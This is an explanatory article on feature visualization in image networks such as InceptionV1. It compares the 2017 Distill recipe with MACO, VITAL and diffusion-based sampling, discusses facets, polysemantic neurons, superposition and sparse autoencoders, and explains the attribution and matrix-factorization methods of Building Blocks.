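The TRIBE v2 experiment shows another way noise can get past the preconditioner. It used a Fourier image with decorrelated colours and a mild penalty on the strength of the waves. In colour, the picture for the face area still had a fine pink and teal overlay, which the paper attributes to the optimizer having three times as many numbers to adjust. In grey, the overlay vanished and the predicted activation barely changed, falling from 0.343 to 0.339. That is still about four times the 0.080 predicted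 for a photograph of a face.

### The 2017 recipe

Unless a caption says otherwise, the pictures in *Feature Visualization* combine preconditioning with transformation robustness. The program runs Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, in a Fourier basis with decorrelated colours. At each step it does the following, in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
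2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Jitter it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The list includes no total variation penalty or learned prior, so the recipe is towards the weak end of the article's regularization scale. This helps readers tell where the content of the pictures came from, because the only facts about photographs built into the recipe are the correlations between colours and the typical strength of each frequency.

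### Does the code still run?

The one-click notebooks for Lucid, which Google released in March 2018, no longer run as written in Colab, Google's browser-based notebook service. Lucid depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and the README of *Lucid* includes a special command for Colab users to switch to that version. Colab dropped TensorFlow 1 on 11 August 2022, according to Google's *Release notes* for the service. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists Lucid as archived, with its last code change on 6 February 2023.

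Running the original code requires an old version of Python with TensorFlow 1. Lucid's introductory notebook can still be read as a static page, which may be enough for someone who only wants to follow the method.

The closest replacement is Lucent, a port to PyTorch, which most researchers now use. According to Lucent's documentation, Lim Swee Kiat made the port, Tom Lieberum developed it further, and the project is under active development. The last change listed on Ecosyste.ms is from 21 March 2025. Before then, a programmer who wanted a simpler version for teaching had copied the project because it failed with Colab's standard libraries, according to the copy's GitHub page, *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*. The March 2025 change may have fixed this, but Colab has since moved to a newer PyTorch, so a beginner will probably need to install particular versions of some libraries.

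Two broader toolkits, Xplique and OmniXAI, also include the method. Xplique builds on Lucid, and Fel and colleagues used it to run their comparisons. OmniXAI has its own implementation, and Salesforce's *Feature visualization (PyTorch)* demonstrates it on the VGG16 network and refers readers to the 2017 article.

### MACO: fixing the strength of the waves

The 2017 recipe works well on InceptionV1 but poorly on many newer networks. To find out why, Fel and colleagues used a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, these pictures contained far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG.

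Their remedy, MACO, uses the fact that a wave has two properties. Its magnitude is its strength, and its phase determines where the light and dark bands fall. People recognize objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitude of every wave at the average for natural photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[\,a(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})))\,], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

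Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $r$ holds the magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the fast waves can't grow however long the program runs. MACO needs only 256 steps and two transformations: a random crop and a little added noise. It also records which parts of the image had large gradients during the search and makes the rest transparent.

Fel and colleagues made 500 class pictures for each of three networks and tested them on six other classifiers. The classifiers recognized the intended class in 48% to 97% of the MACO pictures, depending on the pair of networks, and in 20% to 64% of the pictures made with the 2017 method. MACO improved FID only slightly, lowering it from 257.81 to 241.68 for the transformer ViT and from 318.15 to 312.66 for ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network.

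They also tested 174 people. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with a different part covered in each, and had to choose the copy that would activate a given output unit more. People who had seen MACO pictures chose correctly more often than people who had seen pictures made with the 2017 method. People who had seen the 2017 pictures did not do significantly better than people who had seen none. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT, so this result doesn't directly concern the InceptionV1 pictures in the Distill articles.

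The MACO paper acknowledges a drawback of the method. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, showing it may require a picture that departs from the natural spectrum, which MACO doesn't allow. MACO also fixes the amount of fine detail, so a picture can't be smooth all over, even for a channel that responds most strongly to smooth surfaces.

A natural spectrum also doesn't guarantee that the network will classify the image as expected. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) picked the six neurons that contributed most to a classification and used MACO to make an image that activated them together. ResNet-50 gave this image the original class in 92% of cases, but a vision transformer did so in only 11%. They then replaced the transformer's neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-describes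 the activations using a few active features at a time. This raised the transformer's figure to 99%, so the choice of what to maximize mattered more here than the noise did.

### VITAL: matching photographs inside the network

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximization with matching the activations of reference photographs. For a class, the references are random pictures of it, and for an inner neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most. The optimizer changes its image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for the references.

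The comparison sorts each channel's activations in both images and pairs them by rank. Suppose one channel has the activations 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions of a reference photograph, and 5, 4, 0 and 5 in the generated image. The pairs are 0 with 0, 0 with 4, 1 with 5, and 5 with 5. The program reduces the squared differences, so it lowers the 4 and one of the 5s in the generated image. This discourages the repeated patterns typical of ordinary feature visualization, because repetition produces high activations in too many places.

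Photographs that activate an inner neuron often share a background unrelated to the neuron. To filter out the background, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the neuron. They also keep a minor penalty on total variation.

For their main test they made pictures of ImageNet classes and asked two networks to classify them. One was the network under study. The other was CLIP, a separate network trained on images with captions. The table gives the share of pictures that each assigned to the intended class:

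| Pictures | ResNet50, by itself | ResNet50, by CLIP | ViT-L-16, by itself | ViT-L-16, by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | n/a | n/a |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | n/a | 69.1% | n/a | 64.8% |

DeepInversion, an older method, also matches statistics inside the network, but it can't show inner neurons. MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of MACO's ResNetV2 pictures. The networks and settings differed, but such a large disagreement suggests that MACO's performance depends heavily on them.

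Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate pictures and describe some of them freely. VITAL's pictures received far more high ratings than those from other methods, and people's descriptions of them came closer to the correct class. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a picture for a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and two to three minutes for an inner neuron. Every method they tried, including VITAL, had trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

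These tests show that people and networks can recognize the pictures. They are weaker evidence of what the studied network detects, because the optimizer used photographs of the class as a reference and the 2017 method did not. Görgün and colleagues criticize generative priors because nobody can tell which parts of a picture came from the network and which came from the prior. Their reference photographs create a milder version of this problem. If the top photographs for a stripe detector all showed baseballs, VITAL could draw baseballs unless the relevance scores filtered them out.

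### Sampling many images instead of finding the best one

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes both optimization and the search through photographs. Its criticism of optimization starts from the fact that maximizing $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the activation and $R$ a penalty, means finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. The penalty therefore works as a rough model of natural images. With so many pixels, the most probable image can be quite unlike a typical one.

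For example, suppose an image is random noise, with each of its 150,528 input numbers varying independently around mid-grey on a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The most probable image is uniformly mid-grey, but nearly every image drawn from this distribution is speckled and lies at a distance of about 388 (the square root of 150,528) from the grey one.

When photographs are chosen by an activation threshold, many of them lie just above it because strong activations are rare, so a small change to the threshold can change much of the selection. Choosing only the few photographs with the strongest activations shows only extreme cases from one collection.

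The paper proposes to describe a feature by how it shifts the whole distribution of natural images. Among all distributions with a required average activation, it selects the one closest to the natural distribution $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the activation. Imagine that 90% of photographs have activation 0, 9% have activation 1 and 1% have activation 3. With $\beta = 1$ the shares become about 67%, 18% and 15%. Strong examples become much more common, but the weaker ones don't disappear.

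The paper draws images from $q$ with a method named EnergyDPS. It uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that prediction, and moves the image slightly in the gradient's direction.

The main test used 100 features of the DINOv3 network, taken from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four pictures expressed a common idea, without being told which method had produced it. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model by adjusting its text prompt. The AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest. The methods had been tuned to reach similar activations, so EnergyDPS did not get its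 higher ratings by activating the features less.

The published ratings don't include sets of real photographs, the simplest alternative, so they don't show that the method improves on them. The raters also didn't have to predict what would activate a feature. EnergyDPS needs more time and memory than ordinary optimization. Its diffusion model is also the kind of learned prior that Feature Visualization raised concerns about in 2017, and the EnergyDPS paper concedes that such a prior may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that are important to the network.

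## How do you avoid mistaking one picture for everything a neuron detects?

A picture can be free of noise and still show only part of what a neuron detects. A network that recognizes grocery stores has to respond to rows of fruit, to cashiers and to the outside of the shop. *Feature Visualization* calls each of these a "facet". An optimized image may show one facet or a mixture of several. Rerunning the optimization from different noise is not enough to find the others, since most of the units that Erhan and colleagues studied gave nearly the same picture every time.

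### Finding facets with photographs

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015), Wei, Zhou and colleagues noticed that ImageNet classes such as "orange" and "pool table" contain very different styles of picture. They recorded how training photographs activated one of the network's last layers and clustered the activations. For each cluster, they switched off the units that weren't active, so that only the units used by one style could shape the picture, and optimized an image for the class. *Feature Visualization* summarizes this as optimizing for the centre of each cluster, so the original paper is the better guide for repeating the method.

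The grocery store example comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Their method changes only the starting image:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record 4,096 activations for each.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a flat map where similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
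4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, which gives a blurry image.
5. Start gradient ascent from that image instead of from noise.

For a neuron inside the network, they used the 1,000 photographs that activated it most. The method produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, of cinemas from inside and outside, and of bow ties on people and on cats. The network labelled some of the grocery store pictures "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. These labels make sense because many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit.

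Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this approach had limited success. It also depends on the photographs, because a facet missing from the collection can't supply a starting image. The clustering step returns ten groups however many facets the class has.

### The diversity term

The remedy in Feature Visualization (2017) itself is to optimize several images for the same channel at once, with a diversity term that rewards differences between them. This requires no photographs. Mordvintsev introduced the term and Olah refined its use.

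The program needs a way to measure difference. Comparing pixels would work badly, since moving the same dog's head to the left changes nearly every pixel. The article instead borrows the Gram matrix from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of a painting. For channels $i$ and $j$ of a layer, the entry is

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_n[x,y,i]\; a_n[x,y,j]$$

The entry is large when both channels respond strongly at the same positions. Take a layer with two channels and only two positions. In image A, channel 1 has activation 1 at the left position and channel 2 has activation 1 at the right position, with zeros elsewhere. In image B, both channels have activation 1 at both positions. The Gram matrices are

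$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

To compare them, write each matrix as a list, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2), and calculate the cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products divided by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\frac{2+0+0+2}{\sqrt{2}\times 4} \approx 0.71$$

Two identical images would score 1, and two images that activate entirely different channels would score 0. The diversity term adds up the scores for all pairs of images and puts a minus sign in front:

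$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a \neq b} S(a,b)$$

Here $S(a,b)$ is the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of images $a$ and $b$. The sum counts each pair twice, so images A and B give −1.41. The program improves this number mainly by making the images differ in which patterns occur together. Moving a pattern to another corner barely helps, because the Gram matrix adds up over all positions. Multiplying all the activations by the same factor doesn't help, because the cosine ignores overall size.

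The program maximizes the activations plus the diversity term, which we can multiply by a weight $\lambda$. Suppose two identical images have activation 10 each, for a total of $20 - 2\lambda$. If the second image changes so that its activation falls to 9 and the similarity to 0.71, the total is $19 - 1.41\lambda$, which is higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.7. But with $\lambda$ above 4, even a second image with activation 2 would give a higher total than the identical pair, as long as its similarity to the first was 0. Such an image is poor evidence of what the channel detects, so it helps to check the activation of every image in a diverse set.

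According to the article, the formula above is one of many forms a diversity term can take, and the authors don't yet understand the relative benefits of these forms well.

### A dog's head, fur and a spoon

The article's best example is unit 143 of mixed4a. Ordinary optimization gives a picture with two eyes and edges that curve only downward. Someone who saw only that picture might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.

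The diverse pictures don't fit that conclusion. Some have no eyes, and one contains edges that curve upward. But they share a furry texture, so the article proposes instead that the channel responds mostly to fur. This guess can be checked, because it implies the channel should respond to fur without a head, and perhaps to other things that look like fur.

The article's dataset examples are broadly consistent with the guess. One shows a spoon whose colour and texture are close enough to dog fur to activate the channel, although a detector for dogs' heads would not be expected to respond to a spoon.

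This is a good procedure for a beginner to copy, because you form an explanation from the optimized pictures and then test it on photographs. The most informative pictures are the ones that have no eyes but still activate the channel strongly, since they show that the channel doesn't need eyes. A picture with eyes is weaker evidence of what the channel detects, because the article warns that the pressure to make pictures different can cause unrelated things to appear, and it gives eyes as an example.

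The test is fairly loose because Olah and his co-authors judged the photographs by eye, and the spoon is a single case. A stricter test would compare short-haired dogs' heads with furry rugs.

### Balls that don't separate

The diversity term can reveal whole objects in later layers. Unit 9 of mixed5a responds to balls, and its diverse pictures show several types of ball with quite different surfaces. Feature Visualization acknowledges that the pictures don't separate the types cleanly into, for example, a football, a golf ball and a tennis ball.

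This happens partly because the formula rewards differences between images but doesn't require each image to show only one kind of ball. A picture that is mostly football with some tennis-ball fuzz already differs from one with the opposite mixture. The article suggests that methods based on photographs, such as Wei and colleagues' method, can split facets more naturally but may be less useful for learning how the network will behave on different data.

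### Cats, foxes and cars

Footballs and golf balls are both balls, but some neurons respond to things with less in common. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars, and its diverse pictures include all three. *Feature Visualization* describes such neurons as strange mixtures of ideas. Researchers now call them polysemantic, which Anthropic (2023) defined as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, giving the example of an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

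The diversity term can show that a neuron is mixed, but it can't make the neuron simpler. Feature Visualization (2017) suggests, based on cases like unit 55, that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network, so it looks at combinations of neurons.

### Directions in activation space

If a layer had only two neurons, one for fur and one for wheels, any photograph would produce two activations, which would be the coordinates of a point on a plane. That plane is the layer's activation space. Each neuron is an axis, and a combination of neurons is a direction between the axes. Likewise, a layer with 512 channels has an activation space with 512 axes.

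To visualize a direction $v$, the program maximizes a weighted sum of the activations:

$$v \cdot a = \sum_c v_c\, a_c$$

If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the objective is the usual one for a single channel. If two weights are 1, the program searches for an image that activates both channels. For example, Feature Visualization adds a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and gets a black and white mosaic.

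Feature Visualization also moves gradually from one neuron to another by maximizing $(1-t)\,a_1 + t\,a_2$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. To make the resulting sequence of images look better, Olah and his co-authors added a small reward for similar activations in lower layers and let the images share some of their parameters so that objects would line up. The sequence is therefore smooth partly because of these additions, not only because of the network.

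Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues thought that single neurons were not special directions in a layer's activation space. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), they reported that random combinations of neurons in a high layer seemed as meaningful as single neurons.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this by rotating the axes. A rotation by 45 degrees in the two-neuron example replaces fur and wheels with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

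| Photograph | Fur neuron | Wheel neuron | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. But the first new axis responds equally to dogs and cars, rather like unit 55. If neurons were no more meaningful than other directions, a random rotation of a real layer should leave about as many meaningful axes as before.

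Bau and colleagues tried this on the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, which they had trained to recognize places. They used photographs in which people had outlined more than a thousand concepts. For each channel, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then scored how well these regions overlapped with each concept's outlines. If the marked regions cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50 divided by the 200 pixels in either, or 0.25. Any score above 0.04 counted as a match.

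After a full random rotation, the channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused a smaller drop. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet, and found a significant drop in both.

Neurons were special directions in these networks, but a neuron could still have more than one meaning. When a neuron matched several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match, so they would have counted a neuron that responded to both cats and cars as a detector for just one of them.

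*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which its authors consider broadly consistent with both findings. The two teams also set different standards, since it is easier for a set of photographs to seem to share something than for a channel to match an outlined concept. The article's figure of random directions can't show how common interpretable directions are, because the authors picked the directions for being interpretable. They wrote that they had almost no clue how to select meaningful directions, or whether any existed. Later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* kept neurons as the entries in its semantic dictionaries, while *Activation Atlas* visualized averaged activations.

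### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

For several years, the leading explanation for neurons like unit 55 was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

Two numbers can represent three features if, for example, the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, the value along its direction is 1 and the values along the other two are −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two are present, the value along each of their directions is only 0.5. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as cats' faces and car fronts. With hundreds of neurons, many directions can be almost perpendicular, so the features interfere much less.

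The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause of it. A neuron can also respond to several features because the features lie along axes rotated relative to the neurons, as in the table above, even when there are no more features than neurons.

If superposition is the cause, a sparse autoencoder may be able to undo it, because it rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers, up to mixed3b. She first had to correct a normalization step in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 to match the network in the Distill articles, because the difference changed the network's behaviour significantly.

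Gorton's autoencoders found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered. They also split unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, into two detectors for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the detector for both was an error. When she increased the pressure to use few features, that detector became weaker and the single-curve detectors became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the results depend on a setting the researcher chooses. She presents these splits as examples and doesn't claim to have measured how often they succeed.

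Her way of choosing photographs is useful with or without an autoencoder. She divided the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and drew random photographs from each, because the top photographs alone can wrongly suggest that the feature has a single meaning.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) moved on to mixed4a through mixed4e, the layers that contain units 143 and 55. He found features for animals facing left or right, for parts of animals and for breeds of dog. He often had to rely on photographs because the optimized pictures in these layers were so abstract. Neither he nor Gorton reports results for units 143, 9 or 55, so their work makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that an autoencoder could split unit 55.

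### Were the neurons clean all along?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. He had helped make the original case for it in *Zoom In*, which showed a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now writes that he never saw another such circuit, and that no later part of the network reads the combination back out.

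He also reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars, which appears from its description to be unit 55. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he argues that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This would make unit 55 a harder version of the unit 143 case, where a simpler visual pattern also replaced "dog's head" as the explanation. One could test the idea by drawing plain V shapes, as Cammarata and his co-authors once did with curves. If the drawings activate the neuron only weakly, the V shape can't be the whole explanation.

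Cammarata's main experiment on image networks used altered versions of InceptionV1. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but when he changed the architecture and kept the size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is good evidence that late layers don't have to be hard to interpret. It doesn't make the 2017 pictures of mixed5b any clearer, since they come from the original network, and he found that the original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. He adds that the least legible neurons he followed during training were spreading into neighbouring ideas rather than arbitrary ones.

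The essay's best-known estimate is for a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

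Other researchers disagreed about how significant this is. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the same news report, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Image networks also provide contrary evidence. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-experts rated neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features significantly more interpretable in every layer.

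The evidence for studying neurons in language models comes from more than one essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Cammarata and his colleagues then studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of its neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, though some are polysemantic. It also reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

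inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is legible, there may be a great many to read.

In November 2026, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines what a neuron in a language model adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look polysemantic.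 Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That figure isn't direct evidence about InceptionV1, and "at once" matters because a neuron could respond to a cat in one photograph and a car in the next without ever contributing both ideas together. The approach would still suit unit 55, because its diverse pictures and dataset examples show only what activates it. One would have to trace how mixed5a uses the unit's output when the photograph shows a cat and when it shows a car.

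## How does Building Blocks connect what a network detects to what it decides?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines feature visualization with attribution to try to show what in the middle layers of InceptionV1 makes one class score higher than another. The running example is a photograph of a Labrador puppy beside a kitten, which the network could classify as "Labrador retriever," "tiger cat" or any of 998 other classes.

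### Pictures instead of channel numbers

The activation vector at one position in mixed4d is a list of several hundred numbers. Learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", an example from Google's announcement, doesn't help even an expert.

The article replaces this list with a semantic dictionary, which pairs each activation with the feature visualization of its channel and puts the strongest first. Many of the pictures resemble something familiar, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. A channel's picture is the same for every photograph, so the floppy ear isn't a drawing of this puppy's ear. The photograph determines only how strongly each channel responds and therefore where its picture appears in the dictionary.

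Olah and his co-authors prefer pictures to labels because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the label "floppy ear" would hide those differences. People also recognize things they have no name for, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, and the network may have learned patterns that don't match any human concept. For a network that processes sound, Building Blocks suggests audio clips.

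This is a good argument against relying on words alone, but a picture needs interpretation too. Readers will give it a name, just as Building Blocks does when it describes "floppy ear" detectors. That name can be wrong, as "dog's head" seems to have been for unit 143. One picture of a polysemantic neuron may also show a meaning unrelated to the photograph at hand.

The semantic dictionary is a useful first step for teaching because it adds only one idea to feature visualization. Satyanarayan's *Model Interpretability* slides for a class at MIT follow the same order.

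### One picture for each position

The article gives an overview of the whole photograph by treating the activation vector at each position as a direction and optimizing a picture for it, using the weighted sum from the previous section. In mixed4d, this produces a 14 × 14 grid of 196 small pictures. Across several layers, the grids change from showing edges in mixed3a to showing object parts in mixed4d.

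These pictures show the direction of each vector but not its length. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the same image maximizes both objectives, even though the first response is five times as strong. Building Blocks therefore scales the area of each cell by the length of its vector, so weak responses get small cells.

Some of the grid's orderly look comes from how the program makes it. In *Activation Grids*, a notebook that accompanies the article, a simple version optimizes every picture independently, so neighbouring pictures often clash, with some dog snouts facing left and others right. An improved version finds six groups of similar activation vectors and lets the pictures in each group share some of their parameters. Each picture can still become any image, but similar solutions are easier to find. Two neighbouring snouts may therefore face the same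 way even if the network hasn't detected their direction.

### Activation times gradient

To estimate how a detection affected the answer, the article multiplies its activation by a gradient:

$$A_k[x,y,c] = a[x,y,c]\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a[x,y,c]}$$

As before, $a[x,y,c]$ is an activation and $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The derivative is the rate at which the logit rises with the activation. The product therefore estimates how much the logit would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the rate stayed constant.

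The following invented numbers cover two positions and two channels:

| Position | Channel | Activation | Gradient of the Labrador logit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Puppy's head | Fur | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Kitten's head | Floppy ear | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kitten's head | Fur | 5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

A floppy ear on the kitten would raise the Labrador logit, but the kitten doesn't have one, so the attribution is zero. The strongest activation in the table is fur at the kitten's head, and it lowers the "Labrador retriever" logit. A semantic dictionary would list fur first at that position without showing this effect.

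*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that multiplying an input by its gradient implicitly compares the input with zero. Zero is an arbitrary reference for a pixel, where it means black, but a more natural one for a channel in InceptionV1, where it means that the channel didn't respond.

### Positions, channels and single neurons

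The table has four attributions, but a real layer has about a hundred thousand, so Building Blocks adds them up in different ways. Spatial attribution adds up the attributions of all the channels at each position. In the example, the puppy's head gets 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 and the kitten's head gets −1.0. This shows where the evidence was but not whether it came from the ear or the fur.

Channel attribution adds up each channel's scores across all positions. The floppy-ear channel gets 2.0 and the fur channel gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The total for fur doesn't show that it helped at one position and hurt at the other. If the two effects had been the same size, the channel would have scored zero and looked irrelevant.

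Spatial attribution adapts the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the network's answer. Olah and colleagues object that a single pixel has little meaning apart from its neighbours and that an ordinary saliency map covers only one class. Their version estimates how much each position in a hidden layer contributes to each of the 1,000 classes. Dimensionality reduction combines the results into one map, and readers can point at a position to see the classes it supports most.

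The same formula works between hidden layers if a later activation replaces the logit. For example, a reader can ask which channels in mixed4a contributed to the floppy-ear channel in mixed4d.

Building Blocks uses a modified gradient for its spatial maps, because max pooling gives the plain gradient the checkerboard noise described earlier. It divides the gradient at each pooling window in proportion to the activations, so activations of 6, 3, 1 and 0 receive 60%, 30%, 10% and none of it. The program also cancels the remaining checkerboard. The methods in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), which address the same kind of noise in networks that detect tumours in tissue scans, also produced smoother maps. Smoother maps are easier to read, but smoothness isn't evidence that they describe the network more accurately.

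Keeping every neuron separate would avoid the information lost by adding them up, but nobody could read the result. Even with only hundreds of channels, Building Blocks estimates that a person would need hours to understand the many that have only a slight effect.

### Grouping neurons with matrix factorization

Channels and positions often act together, so the article looks for groups that combine them. It first flattens the block of activations into a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel. In the small example below, the columns are "floppy ear", "fur" and "pointed ear". The rows are the puppy's ear, the puppy's cheek, the kitten's ear and a place where the two animals touch:

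$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&1&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the last matrix is a group of channels. One group combines floppy ears with some fur, and the other combines pointed ears with some fur. The matrix before it gives the strength of each group at each position. The puppy's ear has a strength of 2 for the first group and 0 for the second, and the place where the animals touch has a strength of 1 for both.

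Real activations rarely fit so exactly. The program therefore takes the matrix of activations, $V$, and searches for matrices $W$ and $H$, with no negative entries, that make the squared difference between $V$ and $WH$ as small as possible. This method is called non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF.

The groups are easier to read because NMF bans negative numbers, which makes every position a sum of groups. If negative numbers were allowed, the groups (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, −2) would reproduce the example just as well, but the kitten's ear would be half of the first minus half of the second, which is hard to picture.

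Factorization doesn't reduce the amount of data in this tiny example, but it does in a real layer. Six groups in mixed4c need 196 × 6 + 512 × 6 = 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352. The reader sees even less, because the article shows each group as one optimized picture and one map of where it occurs. The groups are computed for a single photograph, so each new photograph needs new groups.

When the authors ran their code on mixed4d for the puppy and the kitten, the six groups had these attributions, ordered from left to right in the photograph:

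| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Labrador retriever" | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| "Tiger cat" | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The first two groups strongly favour the Labrador, and the last two favour the cat. The fourth group raises both logits by nearly the same amount, so it hardly affects the choice between them. A reader who saw only its score for "Labrador retriever" might think it mattered more.

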